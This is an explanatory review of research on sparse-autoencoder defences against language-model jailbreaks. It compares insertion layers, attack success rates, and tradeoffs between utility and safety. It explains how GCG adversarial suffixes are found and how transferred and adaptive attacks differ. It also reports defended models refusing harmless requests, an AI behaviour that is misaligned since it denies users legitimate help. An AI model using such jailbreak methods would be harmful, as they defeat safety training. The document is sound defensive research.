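# Choosing the layer for a language model defence: robustness against ordinary performance

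## Layers, interventions and attacks

A defence for a language model is any measure that keeps the model from giving harmful answers to people who try to extract them. Many defences sit outside the model, such as filters that check the request or the answer. Others work inside it. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and a defender with access to the model can change what one layer passes to the next. The choice of layer matters because the same change can have very different effects near the input and near the output. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried one such defence at several depths and concluded that it works best in the middle of the stack.

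### The residual stream and relative depth

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors go through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens' vectors to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts a token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

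A layer does not hand on a fresh vector. It computes an amendment and adds it to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f is what that layer computes, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Each layer has its own f, and the attention part of f also takes in the streams of earlier tokens. Layers are numbered from 0, so h(0) is the token's original vector, and the stream at any later point is that vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The equation is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same update but notes that real transformers also normalise their vectors (rescale them to a standard size). This happens inside f, so each layer still adds its output to the stream.

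If a defender adds a vector d to the stream just after layer l, the layers up to l have already run on that pass, but every later layer computes from the altered stream. The final vector therefore changes by d plus the total change d causes in the later layers' outputs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a signal written at one layer as preserved and carried to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues made a more qualified claim, that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do this by reading a signal and writing its negative back. An early change therefore reaches more layers than a late one, but more layers could also undo it. The equation alone does not show which effect is larger.

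Models differ in how many layers they have, so a layer number alone doesn't show how far through the model that layer is. Relative depth is the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, which puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists 42 layers for Gemma-2-9B, an open model whose stream vectors have 3,584 entries. Those layers are numbered 0 to 41, so layer 20 is at 20/41, or about 0.49. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, layer 20 is at 20/25, or 0.80.

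Layer counts can differ between sources. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 43 layers for Gemma-2-9B and 27 for Gemma-2-2B, each one more than Google DeepMind's figure, probably because it counts the original token vectors as a layer. The difference changes relative depth by a negligible amount, about a hundredth, but "layer 20" in one paper may be "layer 19" in another. Relative depth also measures only position, so two models may perform different computations at the same relative depth, such as 0.49.

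### Replacing, adding, retraining

An intervention is any deliberate change to the vectors inside the model, whether made while the model runs or trained into the weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes). The insertion layer is the layer where the intervention applies. Defenders have three main options, and results from one may not hold for another.

A defence can replace the vector. Saiyed and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt vector replaces the original, and all later layers work from it. The language model's weights do not change. In the equation, replacing h with the rebuilt vector ĥ is the same as adding ĥ − h. This difference is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which varies from token to token and is not chosen directly. If every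 token's vector is replaced, later layers have no other access to the information lost in rebuilding. That information could be something an attack or an ordinary answer depends on.

A designer can add a vector to the residual stream. This is usually a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the model towards or away from some behaviour, such as refusing. The designer chooses both the direction and the length. The addition need not remove anything from the stream, but a long enough vector can overwhelm what was already there.

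Defenders can also change the weights, so that chosen layers compute a different function. They may train those layers on examples of good and bad behaviour, or edit them directly, as *From Detection to Refusal* does by rescaling existing weights. Training can teach a layer to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, which a fixed vector added to every request cannot do by itself. Training also makes the insertion layer harder to define. If a defender trains only layers 10 to 15, every later layer still receives a different residual stream, and the visible change in behaviour may arise much later in the network.

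### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, as stories or role-plays. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker generates with an automated search and appends to the harmful request. It often looks like nonsense to a human reader. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can inspect its internal workings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies.

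The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. With hundreds of answers per condition, a program normally judges which ones are harmful, and the score depends heavily on which program is used. Saiyed and colleagues used three evaluators. On black-box jailbreak prompts, the mean ASR of their undefended models was 23.2% with the HarmBench classifier, 44.8% with a second classifier, WildGuard, and 96.0% with a rule based on stock refusal phrases. The last figure is presumably so high because any reply without such a phrase counts as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. ASRs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same evaluator.

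Researchers also measure ASR on harmful requests with no adversarial text added. This no-suffix ASR is rarely zero. If it rises after an intervention, the intervention has damaged the model's own tendency to refuse.

When a request carries a suffix, the result depends on which model the attacker prepared the suffix against. A transferred attack is prepared against one model and tried on another, here usually the undefended model and then the defended one. An adaptive attack is prepared against the defended model itself. Saiyed and colleagues test these cases separately by running each harmful request with no suffix, with one prepared on the undefended model, and with one prepared on the defended model.

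The gap between transferred and adaptive attacks can be large. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured it on a classifier of small photographs that they had trained to resist attacks, which here are slight pixel changes that cause a wrong label. The classifier labelled 88.6% of untouched images correctly, and 87.6% under attacks prepared on an ordinary, undefended classifier. Its accuracy fell to 70.1% under attacks prepared on a different robustly trained classifier, and to 49.1% under attacks prepared on the classifier itself. The limit on how far the attacker could alter the image was the same throughout. Testing only the first kind of attack would have made the model look nearly invulnerable. Similarly, a low ASR under transferred attacks shows that suffixes made for the old model do not work on the new one,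 but not how easily an attacker could find suffixes that do.

### Robustness and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary tasks with no attack present, and much of what researchers know about trading it for robustness comes from image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the two can conflict in a toy problem. One feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can reverse the weak correlations all at once, but not the strong one. A classifier can rely on the strong feature and score 95% with or without an attack, or it can use the weak features and do better on clean inputs but much worse under attack.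 In this problem, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most 19δ, so 99% on clean inputs means at most 19% under attack. Zhang and colleagues then made the tradeoff adjustable with a training method called TRADES, which adds to the usual error term a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The designer sets the penalty's weight. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

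The amount of clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness varies with the task. On handwritten digits, the same increase in weight lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A large loss can also bring very little extra robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training one existing method against a stronger attacker lowered its best clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under the strongest test from 50.7% to 50.9%.

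After years of work, robust models are still usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones and found that the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used an ordinary model with a similar architecture instead of the same one; with exact matches only, the range is 4 to 14 points. In two cases the robust model was more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.4 of a point. The tradeoff is therefore very common in practice, but the proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers only the problem they constructed.

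Researchers on classifiers have also looked for the layers that most need protection. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, ran clean and attacked inputs through a network and, for each layer, divided the size of the change in its output by the size of the clean output. They added a training penalty at the layers where this ratio stood out from the average, which improved accuracy under larger attacks on all three datasets. The ratio measures how much an attack changes each layer's output, but not how much protecting that layer would reduce ordinary performance, which also matters when choosing a layer for a language model defence.

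Language models add a difficulty that classifiers do not. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier that answers "positive" to every input. No attack can change its answer. In their toy problem, its 50% error under attack is the lowest possible, while the classifier that is perfect on clean inputs is wrong 100% of the time under attack. But the constant classifier is also wrong half the time on clean inputs, so its clean accuracy makes the problem obvious immediately. The corresponding language model refuses everything, so it has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

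Clean accuracy on the usual question sets can easily miss a mild tendency to refuse harmless requests. A defended model may answer chemistry exam questions as well as before and still refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, because exam questions seldom look like requests that a model should refuse. The defender of a language model wants it to refuse a harmful request, with or without an adversarial suffix, and to properly answer a harmless request that resembles it, whereas the defender of a classifier wants the same answer before and after an attack. A low rate of harmful answers can also mislead, because a model too damaged to write coherent text gives few of them. Utility, meaning how well the model serves ordinary use, therefore has to include willingness to answer harmless requests and the quality of the answers, alongside accuracy.

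### The claim about early, middle and late layers

The conclusion that Saiyed and colleagues draw from their tests has three parts:

- Early layers give the strongest robustness but may disturb the model's behaviour.
- Late layers are largely ineffective as a place for the defence.
- Intermediate layers offer the best balance.

They report the pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and take it to reflect general properties of how transformers represent text. That is a broad reading, since their comparison across depths used one kind of intervention, replacement by a sparse autoencoder, and scored each depth with transferred attacks.

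The claim that middle layers are best also does not follow from the claims about early and late layers. Suppose that robustness and the loss of utility both fall as the defence is inserted at deeper layers. If the loss of utility falls first, some middle layers give most of the protection for little loss, and the middle is the right choice. If robustness falls first, a defence in the middle layers still disturbs the model but no longer protects it much, so the defender would do better with an early layer or no defence. Even where good middle layers exist, the choice depends on the utility budget, the largest loss of utility that the defender will accept. Someone guarding a system with a narrow purpose may accept the larger loss at an early layer.

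## The experiment that found a balance in the middle layers

In a study published in April 2026, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal inserted sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which other groups had released for research into how language models work, into running models and counted how many jailbreaks still succeeded. In most tests, they kept the SAE at one layer of each model. The claim about early, middle and late layers comes from a smaller comparison, in which they moved the SAE from layer to layer in three models.

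### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes the residual stream vector h of one token and computes a much longer list of numbers, f, which gives the strength of each of the SAE's features:

f = σ(W h + b)

W and b are weights that the SAE learned in training, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. In some SAEs it removes every entry below a threshold. In others, known as top-k SAEs, it keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

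ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each feature has its own fixed direction d, a vector with as many entries as h, and c is a constant vector. The rebuilt vector ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions. The n directions together make up the SAE's dictionary, and n is its width. Training adjusts the SAE to make ĥ as close to h as possible across a large sample of text while using only a few features at a time.

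L0 is the average number of features that are active (nonzero) for a token. An SAE with a lower L0 is sparser, so it rebuilds each vector from fewer features. For Gemma-2-9B, the study used SAEs with about 16,000 features. At an L0 of 68, an SAE of this size rebuilds each 3,584-entry vector from about 0.4% of its features. Many features match something a person can recognise. For example, one feature in an SAE for LLaMA-3.1-8B is most active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an evil character.

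Interpretability researchers usually run an SAE on a copy of the vector h and pass h itself to the next layer. In this study, layer l + 1 receives the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, instead. The SAE doesn't block access to gradients, so an attacker who has the defended model can still prepare suffixes against it.

An SAE "at layer 11" acts on the residual stream as it leaves that layer. Neuronpedia lists one of the Qwen SAEs in the study, *11-RESID-POST-AA*, as acting on the residual stream after block 11. An SAE at the last layer can therefore affect only the final conversion of the stream into scores for the next token.

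### Six models with an SAE at one layer each

The main experiment covered six models and about 218 harmful requests. The researchers created adversarial suffixes for these requests with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box attack. GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find token swaps that might make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. It tries a batch of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats, for 500 steps in this experiment.

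The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of suffixes prepared on the undefended model when they are used against that model and against the same model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) inserted.

| Model | SAE layer | Relative depth | ASR, undefended | ASR with SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 0.46 | 77.3% | 9.2% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.48 | 53.2% | 7.1% | 87% |
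| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.52 | 53.2% | 9.6% | 82% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.61 | 49.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 50 | 0.63 | 43.1% | 18.1% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 34 | 0.76 | 74.8% | 38.5% | 49% |

Every model became much harder to attack with these suffixes, and the overall ASR fell from 59.4% to 17.5%. The three SAEs near the halfway point of their models removed more than 80% of the successful attacks, and the three deeper ones removed about half. Depth may explain some of this difference, but the table cannot show how much, because the deeper group also contains the two largest models and its SAEs came from different makers. Measuring the effect of depth requires moving the SAE within a single model.

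The protection was weaker against other kinds of attack. On black-box jailbreak prompts, the SAEs lowered the mean ASR by about 7 points, to 16.0%, when measured with the HarmBench classifier, and by about 3 points, to 41.4%, when measured with WildGuard. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The rule based on refusal phrases showed no meaningful difference.

The researchers also used a second white-box attack, BEAST, which quickly builds a suffix from tokens that the model already rates as likely. The ASR of transferred BEAST suffixes fell from 20.4% to 9.4%. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the undefended models gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the same requests without a suffix, so adding the BEAST suffixes made the attack less successful. The depth comparison used GCG suffixes, and its results may not extend to jailbreaks that people write by hand.

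### Moving the SAE from layer to layer

Saiyed and colleagues compared SAEs at different depths in Gemma-2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, inserting one at a time and keeping the sparsity fixed within each model. The LLaMA and Qwen SAEs came from a single public suite, which covers every fourth layer of both models with SAEs of the same width, trained on the same mix of text. The Gemma SAEs came from another release and were trained on the version of Gemma without chat training.

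LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28, according to *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, anicka's documentation of a tool that reads vectors from all of them. The table gives the ASR of GCG suffixes that the researchers prepared on the undefended model and tried on the defended one. The last column divides this by the undefended model's ASR, because the three models were not equally easy to attack before the defence was added. LLaMA's undefended ASR comes from the main experiment.

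| Model (undefended ASR) | Layer | Relative depth | ASR with SAE | Share of undefended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (77.3%) | 5 | 0.12 | 0.9% | 1% |
| | 10 | 0.24 | 3.7% | 5% |
| | 20 | 0.49 | 13.9% | 18% |
| | 30 | 0.73 | 8.1% | 10% |
| | 35 | 0.85 | 51.4% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (49.5%) | 3 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 1% |
| | 7 | 0.23 | 0.0% | 0% |
| | 11 | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2% |
| | 15 | 0.48 | 0.5% | 1% |
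| | 19 | 0.61 | 0.5% | 1% |
| | 23 | 0.74 | 7.3% | 15% |
| | 27 | 0.87 | 6.0% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (58.8%) | 3 | 0.11 | 31.6% | 54% |
| | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0% |
| | 11 | 0.41 | 11.0% | 19% |
| | 15 | 0.56 | 16.2% | 28% |
| | 19 | 0.70 | 32.4% | 55% |
| | 23 | 0.85 | 59.6% | 101% |
| | 27 | 1.00 | 53.7% | 91% |

Some of the differences in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. With about 218 requests, a single success changes the ASR by just under half a percentage point. If the requests are a random sample of the harmful requests of interest, an ASR near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The 13.9% at Gemma's layer 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 19%, and the 8.1% at layer 30 with one between about 5% and 12%. A result of 0.9% could come from a true rate as high as 3%, and a result of zero from one as high as 1.7%.

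The Qwen figures are less precise. Each equals a whole number of successes out of 136, and several don't match any whole number out of 218, so the Qwen test probably used 136 requests. The margin of error near 50% would then be about 8 points.

These margins include only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Each row also depends on one SAE and one set of GCG suffixes. A second SAE with the same settings, or a second run of the attack, might give a different ASR, and the comparison has no repeated runs to show by how much.

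### Late layers

The SAE protects less in the late layers of all three models, and the differences are much larger than the margins of error. In Gemma, the ASR rises from 8.1% at layer 30 to 51.4% at layer 35. In LLaMA, the number of successful attacks rises from one at layer 19 to 16 at layer 23. In Qwen, the protection weakens steadily from layer 11 onwards and is gone at layer 23.

But the paper's description of late layers as "largely ineffective" fits Qwen better than Gemma or LLaMA. In Qwen, the results at layers 23 and 27 are both within the margin of error of the undefended model. In Gemma, the SAE at layer 35 still removes about a third of the successful attacks. In LLaMA, the SAE at layer 27 removes 88% of them, although the same defended model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of requests with no suffix. Protection also starts to fail at different depths. At a relative depth of about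 0.7, the ASR is 10% of its undefended level in Gemma, 15% in LLaMA and 55% in Qwen. Choosing the insertion layer for Qwen by copying the relative depth that worked in Gemma could therefore lose more than half of the protection.

Saiyed and colleagues also ran the transfer test in reverse, preparing suffixes on the defended model and trying them on the undefended one. In Gemma, the ASR of these suffixes rises with the depth of the SAE, from 13.4% at layer 5 to 53.2% at layer 35. About half of the suffixes therefore work in either direction at layer 35, which suggests that the SAE there changes little that GCG depends on. In LLaMA, the ASR rises from 19.7% at layer 3 to 45.9% at layer 11 and then falls to 28.6% at layer 27, so the figures do not support the paper's claim that LLaMA shows the same upward trend.

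### Early layers

The claim that early layers give the strongest protection fits Gemma, where the lowest ASR is at the earliest layer tested. In LLaMA, the five layers tested from 3 to 19 had one, zero, two, one and one successful attacks. The paper names layer 7 as the best, but these differences are too small to show that the SAE works better at any one layer in the first 60% of LLaMA in this test.

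The Qwen results contradict the claim. At layer 3, the earliest layer tested, 31.6% of the transferred attacks succeeded, about the same as at layer 19. None succeeded at layer 7, and chance can't explain that difference. The paper's discussion of Qwen describes "early-to-mid layers" as the most robust, which fits the data better than the general conclusion about early layers, but it does not address the poor result at layer 3. The training recipe is an unlikely explanation, because the LLaMA SAE at layer 3 came from the same suite and only one attack succeeded against it. Either something about Qwen's first layers makes the defence less effective there, or this particular SAE is poor.

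### Middle layers

On transferred attacks alone, the middle layers are not the best choice in any of the three models. The paper's example of a good compromise in Gemma is layer 20, at 13.9%. Layers 10 and 30 did better, at 3.7% and 8.1%, although a gap as large as the one between layers 20 and 30 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. In Qwen, layers 11 and 15 did worse than layer 7. In LLaMA, the middle layers did as well as the early ones.

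The case for the middle therefore depends on how much an early SAE disturbs the model. The paper's evidence of this disturbance is the no-suffix ASR, which was 12.2% with the SAE at Gemma's layer 5. If early SAEs did little harm to ordinary performance, the same table would support choosing a layer about a quarter of the way through, because at relative depths between 0.23 and 0.26 the SAE removed at least 95% of the successful attacks in all three models. No other depth in the table did as well in all three.

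"Intermediate" also covers a wide range. For LLaMA, the paper recommends layers 11 to 19, a relative depth of 0.35 to 0.61. With an SAE at a relative depth of 0.56 in Qwen, more than a quarter of the successful attacks still worked.

### Sparsity at a fixed layer

In a separate test, the researchers kept the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer and varied its sparsity. The third column gives the attack success rate on the defended model of suffixes from the undefended model. The last column gives the rate on the undefended model of suffixes from the defended one.

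| Model and layer | Active features per token | Undefended to defended | Defended to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 310 | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| | 138 | 15.6% | 35.8% |
| | 68 | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| | 36 | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| | 11 | 0.9% | 26.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 256 | 2.3% | 48.2% |
| | 128 | 2.3% | 43.1% |
| | 64 | 0.5% | 38.2% |
| | 32 | 0.5% | 35.0% |

In Gemma, the sparser the SAE, the fewer transferred attacks succeed, and most of the change comes between 36 and 68 active features. Saiyed and colleagues call this a dose-response relationship and report it for LLaMA too. The LLaMA evidence is much weaker, because 0.5% and 2.3% correspond to one success and five, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the reverse transfer in LLaMA does fall each time the SAE gets sparser, from 48.2% to 35.0%.

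The Gemma results also affect how to read the depth comparison. An SAE at layer 20 with 11 active features lets through 0.9% of transferred attacks, the same as the SAE at layer 5. So a designer can get the protection of an early layer in the middle of the model by using a sparser SAE. But an SAE with fewer active features rebuilds the vector less accurately, which can damage ordinary answers.

Keeping sparsity fixed is reasonable for a first comparison, but it does not keep the loss of ordinary performance fixed, because the same number of active features may copy the vector well at one layer and poorly at another. Settling the choice of layer would require adjusting the sparsity at each layer until every version of the model had lost the same amount of ordinary performance, and then comparing the ASRs. If the very sparse SAE at layer 20 disturbed Gemma less than the denser one at layer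 5, that would strongly support the middle, whereas if it disturbed Gemma more, the early layer would be better. The study varied depth and sparsity separately, so its results are compatible with either outcome.

### Two dictionaries at the same layer

The main experiment and the depth comparison both used LLaMA-3.1-8B with an SAE at layer 19. Transferred attacks succeeded on 49 of 218 requests (22.5%) in the main experiment and on one of 218 (0.5%) in the depth comparison. The kind of attack was the same in both, but the SAEs were different.

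The main experiment used an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's documentation, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, gives the SAE's L0 as 91. That is between the settings of 64 and 128 in the sparsity test, which let through 0.5% and 2.3% of attacks. If only sparsity mattered, Goodfire's SAE should have let through about 1% or 2%.

The two SAEs differ in several other ways:

- Goodfire's has about 65,000 features, and the one from the public suite has 131,072.
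- Goodfire trained its SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The makers of the suite used about 70% general text, 30% chat and a small amount of deliberately bad advice and insecure code.
- Goodfire removed features that it considered toxic before releasing the SAE.

The removal of toxic features is an obvious possible cause. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) reports that about 30% of features were removed for the 8B model, including "dead" features, which never become active. If the SAE can no longer represent what makes a request harmful, the later layers may not receive enough information for the model to refuse it. Even without a suffix, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave harmful answers more often with Goodfire's SAE (26.1%) than without it (18.8%), which fits this explanation.

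The result for the larger LLaMA model is evidence against this explanation. Its SAE also came from Goodfire, which removed only about 3.5% of the features. Yet the SAE reduced the ASR of transferred attacks by 58%, hardly more than the 55% in the smaller model. This compares two different models, so it doesn't rule the explanation out. The training text or the training method could matter more, and the study did not vary these one at a time.

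In LLaMA, the choice of SAE affected the ASR more than the choice of layer did. Changing the SAE at layer 19 moved the ASR by 22 points, while the largest gap between any two layers in the depth comparison was about 7 points. Someone defending LLaMA this way would have more to gain from trying several SAEs at one layer than from trying one suite of SAEs at several layers.

This is also a problem for the depth comparison itself. An SAE works only at the layer it was trained on, so testing another layer means using a different SAE with its own dictionary. SAEs from a single suite share a training recipe but can differ in quality, so a difference in results between two layers may be partly due to the SAEs. This matters more for isolated results, such as the one at Qwen's layer 3, than for the weakness in late layers, which appears at more than one layer in LLaMA and Qwen and in SAEs from two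 different makers.

### The bottleneck hypothesis

Saiyed and colleagues explain the protection with what they call a representational bottleneck. An attacker searches for a suffix that puts the model's internal vectors into a state that leads to a harmful answer. In the undefended model, those vectors can take almost any value. With an SAE in place, every later layer receives only vectors that the SAE can build from a few of its features. A suffix that relied on vectors the SAE can't build stops working, and a new one is harder to find. Part of this explanation is consistent with Goodfire's own description of its SAEs as capturing only a fraction of what the model computes, which means the rebuilt vector always loses some information.

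The sparsity results in Gemma fit the hypothesis, since fewer attacks succeeded with a tighter bottleneck. The paper also reports that gradients changed less from step to step during the attack when an SAE was in place, and it examines which features the suffixes activate.

For the feature study, the researchers listed the most active SAE features for each suffix and measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.36 between two adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and a random text. If the lists are of equal length, two suffixes share about half of their features, while a suffix and a random text share about a sixth. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this is why suffixes made for one model often work on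 another.

The paper's other overlap figures weaken this conclusion considerably. The random texts had an average overlap of 0.33 with each other, nearly as high as the 0.36 among suffixes. In Gemma, the GCG suffixes and the random texts had the same internal overlap, 0.38. In Mistral, the random texts were slightly more alike than the suffixes. The suffixes were clearly more alike only in LLaMA, at 0.37 for GCG against 0.28 for the random texts. The fourfold difference that the paper emphasises therefore mostly shows that suffixes and random texts are different kinds of text, which activate different features. In two of the three models, the suffixes are no more similar to one another than random texts are.

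The overlap result also does not fully support the explanation. The overlap concerns the most active features in the SAE's dictionary, which the SAE is most likely to keep when it rebuilds the vector. If the attack depended mainly on these features, it should pass through the SAE fairly well. Most transferred attacks fail, which suggests that they depend on something the SAE discards, such as weaker features or parts of the vector that no feature represents. That would be consistent with a bottleneck, but the shared features would not be the reason the defence works.

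A simpler explanation is that GCG suffixes are fragile. The search tunes them closely to one model, so almost any disturbance of the vectors might break them. The paper's review of earlier defences mentions one that adds random noise to the input token vectors and reduces GCG's ASR on another model, Vicuna, from 94% to 0%. That noise involves no dictionary or sparse features. Adding random error of the same size as the SAE's reconstruction error, at the same layer, could separate the two explanations. If the random error blocked as many attacks as the SAE, the sparse features would have little to do with the protection.

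The feature and gradient measurements and the sparsity test each used one insertion layer per model, so none of them tests the effect of depth. The bottleneck hypothesis alone does not predict that an SAE should work better at one layer than at another. But in Qwen, SAEs of the same width and sparsity blocked every transferred attack at layer 7 and none at layer 23.

To explain the depth pattern, Saiyed and colleagues also suggest that an early SAE acts before the features that drive the attack have fully formed, and that these features are more stable by the late layers. They infer this from the success rates and do not measure how the features develop. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the result at Qwen's layer 3, where the SAE acts earlier than at layer 7 but protects much less.

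### Replication and the models tested

The SAEs in the depth comparison are public and the models are open, so other researchers could repeat it at modest cost. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work is *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, finds the SAE features that differ, and shifts those features while the model runs. Across four models and thirteen attacks, this method gave a tradeoff between safety and utility as good as or better than comparable methods without an SAE. This supports using SAE features in a defence, but it does not test replacing the original vector with the rebuilt one, which is the intervention behind the depth results.

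The three models in the depth comparison are also similar in size and age, with 7 to 9 billion parameters and release dates between June and September 2024. The study included two larger models, Gemma-2-27B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, but tested each at only one layer, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds in larger models. Companies now deploy newer models, many of them far larger.

*Safety Dictionary Top-K* provides suitable SAEs for some newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each SAE has 65,536 features, of which 64 are active at a time, and was trained on equal numbers of vectors from the base model and its chat version. These models are about the same size as the three in the depth comparison, so repeating the comparison on them could test whether the pattern holds in newer models. Testing whether it holds at a larger scale would require SAEs at many layers of a much larger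 model.

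## What counts as utility

The case for putting a defence in the middle layers depends on how much an early defence damages ordinary performance. Ordinary performance covers several abilities, and a defence can badly damage one while barely affecting another. The best layer may therefore depend on which ability researchers measure.

### Knowledge, instruction following and fluency

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use it to check whether a modified model has kept its knowledge and reasoning. The model often only has to pick a letter, so it can score well without writing a sentence.

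IFEval tests whether a model does what a prompt asks. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues wrote roughly 500 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. The program checks only these requirements, so a long enough response would satisfy the first one even if it were nonsense. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses IFEval, alongside IFBench, a newer and harder test that has 58 types of constraint.

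Knowledge and instruction following can change separately. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting training examples and found that improvements on knowledge benchmarks did not carry over to IFEval.

Fluency is the readability of the model's text, which a second language model usually scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta, a defence that shifts selected SAE features while the model runs. They had a judge model rate replies from 1 to 5 for clarity and organisation, then rescaled the ratings to a score out of 100. With CC-Delta set for maximum safety on Qwen2.5-7B, fluency fell from 99.8 to 6.1, while MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 73.4%, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the loss of fluency.

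The fluency scores also need careful interpretation, because the judge rated replies to harmful requests, which some defences garble on purpose. Circuit Breakers, one such defence, reduced Qwen's fluency score to 1.9 but lowered its IFEval score by only about 3 points, so it may have had little effect on ordinary users. With CC-Delta at maximum safety, IFEval fell from 80.2% to 30.0%, so that defence clearly damaged ordinary replies as well.

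*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also compares whole replies to everyday requests, using AlpacaEval, in which a judge model chooses between the replies of the defended and undefended models. A win rate of 50% means neither is better overall. This measure can detect losses that barely show in MMLU scores. For LLaMA-3-8B, a defence that processes several reworded copies of each prompt reduced the win rate to 31.8%, while the MMLU score fell from 66.7% to 62.8%.

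### Refusing harmless requests

A defence can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. XSTest measures this with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench does the same with many more prompts, about 16,000 in a 20% sample.

Knowledge benchmarks can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. The model then refused 55.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 21.6%. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by a point.

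Over-refusal also tends to appear gradually as a defence gets stronger. Shen and colleagues pushed models along an internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In one example, the undefended model refused to write a racist letter about a colleague's marriage but answered when the attacker asked how people had written such letters in the past. With a moderate push, the model refused that question too but still wrote a letter celebrating the marriage. With a stronger push, it also refused to write the celebratory letter.

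No single measure detects every kind of damage. The table compares two useless models, one that refuses every request and one that writes only garbled text.

| Measure | Refuses everything | Writes garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | Near 0% |
| MMLU, scored by choice of letter | May be normal | May be normal |
| IFEval | Very low | Low |
| Fluency | High | Near 0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, counted by stock phrases | 100% | Low |

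Both models look perfectly safe, and MMLU might not reveal either failure. IFEval would show a problem in each model, and the last two rows would identify each one.

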